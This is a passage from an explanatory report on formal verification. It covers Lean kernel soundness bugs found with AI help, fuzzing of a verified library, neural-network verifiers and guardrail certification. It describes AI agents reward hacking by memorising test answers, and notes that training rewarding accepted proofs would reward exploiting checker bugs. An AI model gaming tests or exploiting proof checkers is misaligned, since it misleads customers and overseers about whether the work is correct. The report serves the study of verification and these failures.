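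Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, their term for optimising the measure instead of the goal. The memorised answers are clearly reward hacking, but an agent that tries to make the features work together and fails produces the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which a lack of skill explains at least as well as a tendency to exploit tests. In either case, passing the visible tests misleads the customer into thinking the software works.

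### How much of intent can a specification capture?

Some people doubt, with good reason, that intent can ever be written down completely. Brun and colleagues observe that users and developers don't always know exactly what they want, that they leave obvious assumptions unstated, and that requirements change as people see what they get. For some software, it is unclear what a full specification would look like. Lahiri asks what a postcondition means for a program that responds to events in no fixed order, or for a system that trains a model.

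A specification can be useful without being complete. Almost everyone wants a program not to crash, hang or read memory that it shouldn't, and engineers can check these properties without asking users what they want. The drone with rewritten software in DARPA's programme kept its attackers out, although nobody had proved that it flew correctly.

Models can supply partial specifications too. According to Lahiri, postconditions that models wrote from descriptions in everyday language caught one in eight of a collection of real bugs in large Java projects, including some that an older tool had missed. At the other extreme, a system called 3DGen turned the published standards for 20 network data formats into formal specifications, from which a compiler generated provably correct code for reading the data. Committees had spent years on those standards, so the intent was already written down in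 unusual detail.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The doubters are right that no procedure can certify that a specification contains everything a person wants, and none of the methods above is meant to. But each clause still excludes every program that violates it, as the defenders say, even if the specification leaves other things out. The problem arises when someone presents a partial guarantee as a complete one. In the experiment by Vempaty and colleagues, Dafny had proved that the programs without postconditions end, but the word "verified" suggested that it had also proved their answers right.

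People who can't write formulas can also supply partial specifications. If asked whether a patient with a reading of 300 should get no insulin, a doctor would say no, which rules out the always-zero pump. Asking about an hour of full doses would expose the missing limit on the total, but a person or a tool has to come up with that question.

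## What can go wrong after a proof has been accepted?

Suppose the insulin pump's specification has every clause the patient needs, and Lean has accepted a proof that the program meets it. The patient still depends on Lean having checked the proof correctly, on the compiler having translated the program faithfully, and on the pump's processor. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything that must work for a proof to mean anything. It has seven main layers:

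- the statement, which must express what people wanted to know;
- the axioms and any steps the proof skips, which must be true;
- the kernel, which must reject every invalid proof;
- the compiler, which must produce machine code that does what the proved text describes;
- the runtime, the ready-made code that gives a running program memory and access to files;
- the operating system, which must respond to the program's requests as the proof assumes;
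- the hardware, which must carry out each instruction correctly.

An accepted proof also depends on the logic itself. As *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains, a proof of safety shows that a statement about a mathematical model of the program follows from the axioms. If the axioms contradicted one another, the statement could still be false, and even a true statement about the model may not hold for the real machine.

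### The statement, the axioms and the compiler

A valid proof can answer the wrong question. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution, checked in Lean, to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof also passed checkers built by members of the Lean community. But *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Superinteressante's interview with Leonardo de Moura, reports that mathematicians disagree about whether the proof answers the original question.

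An axiom is a claim that the proof assistant accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and users can add more or use "sorry" to skip a step.

Extra axioms can also enter through the compiler, as Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates. The security company's bogus proof has only a few lines, while Anthropic's formal proof of the theorem has 13 million. The bogus proof uses a function that extracts part of a text. If that part starts extremely far beyond the end of the text, Lean's logical definition of the function gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean's native_decide command runs compiled code and accepts the result as proof. The company could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, which is a contradiction from which any statement follows.

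The kernel was not at fault, because native_decide adds an axiom that the compiled code is correct. Lean can print the axioms a theorem depends on, and for this theorem it listed that axiom along with the three standard ones. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. A verified program could have the same kind of fault without any extra axiom, because people prove theorems about the logical definition but run the compiled code.

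### The kernel and the "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a paper on a large collaborative project in Lean, defines a soundness bug as a fault in the kernel that allows someone to prove a false statement. With such a bug, one can prove False, a statement that is false by definition and from which every other statement follows. The paper calls these bugs rare, but several came to light in 2026.

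The best-known case concerns the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have tried to settle for almost a century. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof that contained no "sorry" and that Lean accepted, but the disproof was invalid.

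De Moura's postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the error to how the kernel handled certain data types. Lean users can define types that contain one another, as when each branch of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a nested type by building an auxiliary type. If the containing type (the list, in this example) had a parameter that its contents never used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. A user could therefore prove False by supplying an ill-formed expression for that parameter.

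Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the fault. Lean's front end, which translates what users write into the kernel's simpler language, checks those parameters too. The exploit needed a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel.

Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda checked the parameters that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a data structure, nanoda didn't verify the name of the structure's type. The disproof contained such an expression in the place that Lean's kernel didn't check.

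Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suspects that models had only recently become strong enough to find the Lean bug.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. An hour later, Lean's developers pushed a fix that makes the kernel check the parameters it had skipped. The Lean (2026) release note for version 4.32.2, from the same day, urges anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official one because its code for these types is a port of the official code.

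Other proof assistants have had such bugs too. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 helped find seven in Rocq's kernel. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, acknowledges in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and that another could turn up tomorrow.

### Further faults in Lean's kernel

Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers repaired another kernel bug. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean (2026) release note for version 4.32.1. It did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest, but the Collatz bug did. The Lean (2026) release note for version 4.33.0, from 10 August, lists five soundness faults, including these two. Two of the five could make comparator accept a false proof unless its user also ran an external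 checker such as nanoda.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False. The Lean (2026) release note for version 4.33.1 describes them along with the other checkers' results, shown here with the Collatz bug for comparison:

| Fault in Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel skipped some parameters of nested types (Collatz) | Not affected, but an older version accepted the disproof | Affected |
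| The kernel's answer to whether two expressions are equal depended on which questions came before | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
| If the kernel couldn't tell whether an expression was a proposition, it assumed not | Accepted the false proof | Probably not affected |
| A counter in the runtime overflowed and corrupted the kernel's memory | Not affected | Not reported |

The last of these faults was in the runtime and required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. A kernel may be small, but it depends on a good deal of other code, and Lean's official kernel uses the runtime like any other program. Lean also relied on an arithmetic library called GMP, and bugs in older versions could make Lean accept false results in rare cases.

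Each of Selsam's exploits needs a deliberately constructed input, according to the Lean (2026) release note for version 4.34.0. None works through ordinary Lean code, so the faults matter for proofs from an untrusted source. An AI agent may be such a source even if its owner is honest, because training that rewards a model for every accepted proof would also reward it for an exploit.

### The runtime and the test of lean-zip

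In April 2026 Gopinathan, who writes as kirancodes, tested lean-zip, the verified compression library that AI agents had built. Gopinathan gave a Claude agent the code without the theorems or documentation, because an agent that knew the code was verified might have given up early. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. It wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses in zlib, and ran 16 fuzzers, which executed the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours.

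The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere that a 156-byte file could trigger. A ZIP archive records the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip's archive parser tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure against the archive's actual size. If the recorded size was several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program ran out of memory and crashed. This is a denial-of-service bug, because an attacker can use it to stop the program. The agents that built lean-zip had not proved any theorems about the parser.

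The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, and it calculates the sum in a 64-bit number, which starts again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the archive gives the largest possible size, the result is

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the machine stores as 23.

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes but lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. The excess overwrites whatever is next in memory. Attackers often use such a buffer overflow to take control of a program. At the time of the test, the bug affected every version of Lean 4. A size check in lean-zip's parser would have prevented both crashes, but other Lean programs would still have had the faulty runtime.

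lean-zip's main theorem survived the test, since it concerns data already in memory and doesn't mention reading files. The result also speaks well for the Lean language. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the lack of memory faults to Lean's type system, so some of the credit belongs to the language instead of the theorems. A search for crashes is also weak evidence about wrong output, for which the theorem remains the better guarantee.

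### The operating system and the hardware

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, had found much the same pattern nine years earlier. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. Such systems are notoriously hard to get right, because messages can arrive late, twice or never, and any server can crash. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed the code and simulated faulty networks and disks. They found 16 bugs:

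- Eleven were in the shim layer, the code between the verified program and the operating system, or in the libraries and runtime it uses. Nine of these could crash or hang a server.
- Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could let incorrect programs pass.
- Two were in specifications. IronFleet's didn't require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the protection against duplicates, and the program still passed verification.

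In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers agree on their data. These were the parts the proofs covered. They did find protocol bugs among the known faults they examined in mature unverified systems.

Many of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the operating system. For example, when a Verdi server restarted, it tried to open a file with a snapshot of its data, and it treated any failure as a sign that no snapshot existed. But even an operating system that is working correctly can fail to open a file because too many others are open. The server would then answer requests as if it had done no earlier work.

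Another Verdi server crashed because of code that Coq had generated from a verified function. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function called itself so many times that it ran out of the memory reserved for such calls. The proof did not cover memory use.

Derek Jones objected on a mailing list for safety engineers that the contrast with unverified systems is unfair. He proposed testing which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources (Jones 2017, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*). That is the right question for a manager with a budget, but the study cannot answer it. The absence of protocol bugs still shows that the proofs worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

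Fonseca and colleagues count hardware as part of the trusted base but did not look for faults in it. Such faults do occur. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions. A correctness proof for a program that divides numbers would not have revealed the fault, because the proof assumes that the processor divides correctly.

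### How people check the checkers

A small kernel leaves less code to trust, and a list of axioms shows any unproved assumptions. Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's forum that a tool for checking untrusted proofs shouldn't rely on the printed list, because the code that prints it may have bugs. Rute proposed that one party write the statement, an untrusted agent supply the proof, and the tool confirm that the proved theorem matches the original statement. Lean's comparator performs this check.

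Independent kernels guard against bugs in the official one. Lean's developers run a public site where anyone can submit a kernel, and when two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. Even so, nanoda shared one of the faults that Selsam found, and lean4lean had the Collatz bug.

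The Lean community combined these defences in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely connected with the prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, so nobody could check it by reading. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the joint statement in which the communities behind Lean and its library Mathlib describe their checks:

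1. Experts had already reviewed the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code, and they obtained identical exports of the proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the export. It contains no program that could run, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

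The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. These proofs assume set theory, so they replace trust in Lean's logic with trust in a much older system.

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the proof. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that one day later the official kernel was still checking the full export. The two accounts may refer to different runs, because the official kernel had accepted all 175,187 modules of the code by then.

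Testing can check what the proofs leave out. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that simulates duplicate messages, half-finished disk writes and operating system errors, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found. Testing can focus on a few hundred lines, because almost all the bugs were where verified code meets unverified code.

### Does pressure from AI weaken trust in proofs?

One reason to trust proof checkers less is that AI has made them easier to attack. Between July and September 2026, people using AI found several ways to prove False in Lean, and one of these proofs passed two kernels. Someone who receives a proof from a stranger, or from an agent with a strong incentive to succeed, should therefore rely less on a single kernel's acceptance of it.

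However, anyone who has kept a proof can check it again. Once the developers have fixed a kernel, a proof that relied on the fault will fail, while a sound one will normally pass. The faults that AI finds also lead to repairs. After the summer's reports, Lean's developers added extra checks as well as fixes. Nobody knows how many faults remain, but finding them seems likely to make proofs more trustworthy over time, provided that people recheck old proofs and use current versions of several kernels.

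For users of verified software, faults in code outside the proof are probably a greater danger than kernel bugs. Someone has to construct an input deliberately to exploit a kernel bug, whereas a damaged archive, a full disk or a slow server can expose a fault outside the proof. Rechecking the proof would not reveal such faults, so developers have to test the surrounding code or extend the proof to cover it, as lean-zip's developers could have done with its archive parser.

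## Can a trained neural network be proved to behave correctly?

Verification software can prove some properties of trained neural networks, including one with 138 million parameters. Most of these properties concern small changes to one input, such as a photograph. The function that finds the largest number in a list had an invariant because a programmer designed its loop for a purpose. A trained network has no such design, so a verifier has to analyze the arithmetic itself.

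### A network with two units

A network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers that training has fixed, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. Many networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Consider a tiny network whose input *x* is a number between −1 and 1, and whose output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

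The specification requires *y* to be at most 1.5. A simple verifier computes the range of each unit separately. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−*x*), so *y* must lie between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. It includes the case where both units output 1, which can't happen because they receive the same *x* with opposite signs.

The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least 0, the second unit gives 0 and *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is at most 0, the first unit gives 0 and *y* equals −*x*, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

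Working out ranges layer by layer, from the input to the output, is called bound propagation. In branch-and-bound, the verifier computes bounds but also splits any case they don't settle, repeating until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. If the specification had required *y* to be at most 0.9, the verifier could have stopped as soon as it tried *x* = 1.

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is never above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is never above (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, *x* cancels out, leaving *y* ≤ 1. Linear bound propagation carries such lines through the network instead of plain ranges, so it preserves some connections between units. But each line leaves a gap between the bound and the unit's actual output. At *x* = 0, for example, the first line is at 0.5, while the unit outputs 0. These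 gaps accumulate in a deep network, so the best verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting.

### Why exact verification can take so long

A unit is undecided if the sum it receives can be either positive or negative over the range of inputs under study. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, because the verifier may have to check positive and negative sums separately. Twenty undecided units can produce up to about a million cases, and 300 can produce up to 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verifier seldom has to check them all, because splitting one unit into its two cases often decides other units too. A narrow range of inputs also leaves most units decided from the start, so a very large network can be easier to verify for tiny input changes than a small network for large changes.

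No known method is fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. This means a violation is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but a fast method for finding violations in every network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have none. One of these is the automatic solvers' task of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a logical formula, such as "*p* or not *q* or *r*", is true.

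A network can encode such a formula. It receives a number from 0 to 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For the clause above, the unit ReLU(*q* − *p* − *r*) gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Inputs such as 0.5 could make all these units give 0 even when the formula can't be made true, so for each variable the network also computes ReLU(*p*) − ReLU(2*p* − 1), which is 0 when *p* is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network's output is the sum of all these terms. It is 0 for some input if, and only if, the formula can be made true. Anyone who could quickly prove or refute "the output is always above 0" for every network could therefore quickly solve the logical problem.

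The organisers of an annual contest for verifiers use networks of this type because they know the right answers in advance. In 2026 four verifiers solved all 100 of them, with formulas of up to 100 variables (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). NP-completeness describes only the worst case, and many practical cases are easier.

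The amount of computation needed to verify a network also depends on how the network computes its answers. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more undecided units. The two best verifiers in the contest still solved all 120 problems in a set that included such networks, but the third-placed verifier solved only 78 per cent. Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, much as programmers can write code that is easier to prove correct.

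### What verifiers can do in 2026

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that extended a standard method for solving linear equations and inequalities to networks with ReLU. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has 300 units, takes in five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as a turn to the left or right. They wrote ten properties to check. Some took days, and the program never finished checking others. In 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 of the contest's ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

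The contest has also grown. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 results include 13 verifiers. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, settled 3,164 of the problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table below gives its results on six of the 24 sets of problems.

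| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for sentences already turned into numbers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

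For the image classifiers, the property is local robustness, which requires the network's answer for a correctly classified image to stay the same under every change that alters no colour value by more than a stated amount ε. The 18 problems for VGG16 range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image, so the network's size is a poor measure of how much the proofs cover. The small transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify, even though VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters.

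α,β-CROWN's overall success rate of 94 per cent should not be expected on an arbitrary network. The contestants voted on which problem sets to include and could adjust their tools to each set. On 60 problems that Konstantin Kaulen chose partly because they had defeated α,β-CROWN in earlier runs, it settled 38.

Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote the second-place verifier, Vibecheck, over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems without a recorded wrong answer. Nobody has proved it correct, so the evidence of its correctness comes from these test results.

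### Wrong answers and rounding errors

Most of these verifiers have no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so their users have to trust a large program. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. In 2026 α,β-CROWN gave one answer that counted as wrong, while the fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94. Agate, a newcomer, gave 955, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that prepares counterexamples. These totals include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false claims of proof.

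A large score can also be hard to interpret. A verifier called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. But the set's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so Ladner and colleagues caution that it may not expose a verifier that claims proofs wrongly. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

Rounding is a subtler source of error. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. The order of the additions varies between machines and software libraries, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different computers.

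Such rounding errors can invalidate a claimed proof. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched systematically for cases of this and found images that a verifier had certified as robust even though a change within the permitted limit altered the network's answer. They also built networks specifically to make another verifier give wrong results. The verification method was sound for exact arithmetic, which neither the verifier nor the network used.

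Rounding also affects how the contest is scored. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small margin, so one verifier could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both answers would count as correct. Since 2026 they have required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, and they run the network on that input in one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the verifier gets its points, but its answer doesn't count against another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the organisers' run also involves rounding.

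A verifier can avoid the problem by always rounding its bounds outwards, so that the true value stays inside them. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check, as in proof-carrying code.

### How many answers come with a guarantee?

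Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. Kaulen trained six networks with current methods and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of these networks. CIFAR-10 contains small images in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. Colour values run from 0 to 255.

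| Images and largest change to a colour value | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Unsettled at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1, wider network | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 correctly, so making these networks provable lowers their accuracy considerably. Of the two networks in the first rows, the wider one is more accurate but has a lower certified accuracy and more unsettled images. It may be the more robust of the two, but the verifier could not establish this in the time allowed.

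### Randomised smoothing

A method called randomised smoothing gives guarantees for much larger networks because it never examines their units. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Suppose the network gives the most common answer, A, with probability *p*_A, and the runner-up, B, with probability *p*_B. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the answer stays the same for every image within the distance

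R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. The formula comes from considering the worst possible network. If someone shifts the image by a distance *r*, the probability of A can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *r*/σ), and that of B can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) + *r*/σ). These bounds are equal at *r* = R, so A remains the most common answer at any shorter distance.

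For example, suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5. If A has probability 0.9 and B has 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.64 evenly over the 150,528 colour values in an image for VGG16, each value changes by 0.0017, which is less than half of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

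The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, so it doesn't cover a single run of the original network. It also holds only with high probability, because a program has to estimate *p*_A by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, an estimate with 99.9 per cent confidence limits R to about 3.8σ. More noise would increase the radius but make the images harder to recognise. The guarantee also doesn't cover a rotation or change of lighting that alters the image by more than R, however natural the result looks.

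Within these limits, the method works on realistic photographs. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 71 per cent on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, for a distance of 0.5. That figure can't be compared directly with those in the table, which come from exact proofs and are based on a different measure of distance.

### "This image shows a pedestrian"

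Neither kind of guarantee means that the network's answer is right. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is completely robust, just as the insulin pump that never gave insulin met its specification. To measure certified accuracy, people supply the right answers for the test images, and the proofs extend those answers to nearly identical images, but nobody has labelled the images that a car's camera will take in future.

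Researchers concentrate on local robustness largely because they can write it as a formula, using only an image, a number ε and the network's answer. A specification for detecting pedestrians would have to define, in terms of colour values, every image that shows one, including images of people in costumes, behind parked cars or reflected in windows. Anyone who could write that definition could use it to detect pedestrians without training a network.

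Robustness still has value, because a network that gives different answers for two images that no person could tell apart must be wrong about at least one of them. A correct network must therefore be locally robust to changes too small to alter what the image shows. Local robustness also rules out a known type of attack, in which someone makes such a change deliberately.

Specifications are easier to write when a network's inputs are a few measured quantities, because engineers can often state what they need over the whole range. For a network in the insulin pump, a verifier could check every sequence of ten readings at once, and it would either prove that the network satisfies the two clauses about the dose or find a counterexample.

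The contest includes problems of this sort. One set concerns small networks that certify whether a controlled machine can stay within its safety limits. The properties must hold in every state the machine can be in. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems in this set, proving six and refuting six. Other problems concern whether a network's plan for an electricity grid respects the limits on power and voltage.

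For cameras, some researchers replace the missing definition with a second network that generates images. In one set of problems from Stony Brook University, the generator produces a picture from the distance to a car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and another network estimates the distance from that picture. A verifier can then check whether the estimate is close to the original distance for whole ranges of these five numbers. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved this for 8 of the 21 problems and disproved it for 12. These proofs depend on the generator, so they don't cover street scenes that it never produces.

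Another set, MetaRoom, uses detailed measurements of real rooms to calculate what a camera would record if it moved slightly. The specification has a clear physical meaning, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Because of such limits, engineers combine proofs with statistical tests and with simple programs that monitor the network in operation.

### What has been proved about language models

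Results for language models are far more limited and cover parts of models or small networks attached to them. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and see its outputs would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A proof needs a set of inputs with more structure, such as all sentences that follow a simple grammar.

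Language also lacks a good equivalent of a small change in colour, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and rewriting the whole sentence can preserve it. The sentence classifier in the contest uses a common workaround. Its designers took questions such as whether a chatbot is human, wrote variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variation into 30 numbers. The verifier then checked whether a small network gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all the variations. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a box can contain points that correspond to no sentence.

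Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, used a similar idea for guardrails, classifiers that are supposed to stop harmful text. They trained three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and enclosed the internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts in boxes. A guardrail's last step multiplies each number *x*ᵢ in the representation by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results with a constant *b*. If *x*ᵢ lies between *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ, the lowest possible score is

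Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*.

If the guardrail's lowest score in the box were above the threshold for harmful text, it would catch everything in the box. All three guardrails failed this test, however the researchers drew the boxes. The failures are only limited evidence of danger, because Kezins and colleagues can't turn a failing point back into a text, and there may be no text that produces it. Passing would also have been limited evidence of safety, because a box can leave out many toxic texts. For Llama, a single box drawn from most of the toxic texts contained only 23 per cent of those the researchers had held back.

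Some proofs cover parts of a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives certified bounds on attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different words, in the first two layers of GPT-2. The bounds hold for small neighbourhoods of five sample inputs. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and this version has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG16. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), verifiers do not scale to the whole model. Bounds can be carried through the attention layers, but they often become too loose to be useful. Tighter bounds would still not provide a specification for an honest or helpful answer.

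### Basing a proof on an explanation

The verifiers described so far do not use what a network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's parameters, how it reaches its answers. If researchers find the method, they can use it to shorten a proof, just as the invariant shortened the proof of the list function.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, tests this on the same task as the list function. They trained small transformers, with a single attention layer, to find the largest of *K* numbers. With 64 possible numbers and lists of four, there are 64⁴ (about 17 million) lists. A program could prove the network's exact accuracy by running it on every list and counting the correct answers, but the number of lists grows exponentially with *K*.

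The explanation is that the network gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A shorter proof handles these two steps separately. It calculates the least attention each possible largest number could receive and checks whether that is always enough for the network to output that number. Each calculation covers a great many lists. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof, which use the explanation to different degrees, and applied them to 151 trained networks.

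The result is a lower bound on accuracy, for example that the network is right on at least 90 per cent of lists. The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, because the program that computes it uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. A poor explanation leads to a bound too low to be useful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to measure an explanation's quality, using the height of the bound and how little computation the proof needs.

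The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. These come from small irregularities in the parameters that seem to follow no pattern and that the explanation leaves out. The irregularities mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the same direction. Their effects build up from one step to the next, which lowers the bound. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead of using the worst case, which would make larger networks easier to handle but would no longer be a proof.

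A follow-up paper by Wilson Wu and colleagues, also from 2024, covers networks that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Their explanation of how the networks work led to a proof that ran three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. Proofs based on earlier explanations of these networks had given no useful bound on accuracy, so the result is an improvement even though a threefold saving on 14,400 cases matters little in itself.

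For large language models, researchers don't yet have explanations this precise. They usually train a simpler stand-in for part of the model, in which only a few features are active at a time and each has a label that people can understand. Ladner and Althoff tested whether these features stay the same when the wording changes. In one layer of GPT-2, they compared the 20 strongest features before and after replacing a single word with a synonym. Of all the features that appeared in either set, at most 27 per cent appeared in both. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next word changed in 21 per cent of such cases.

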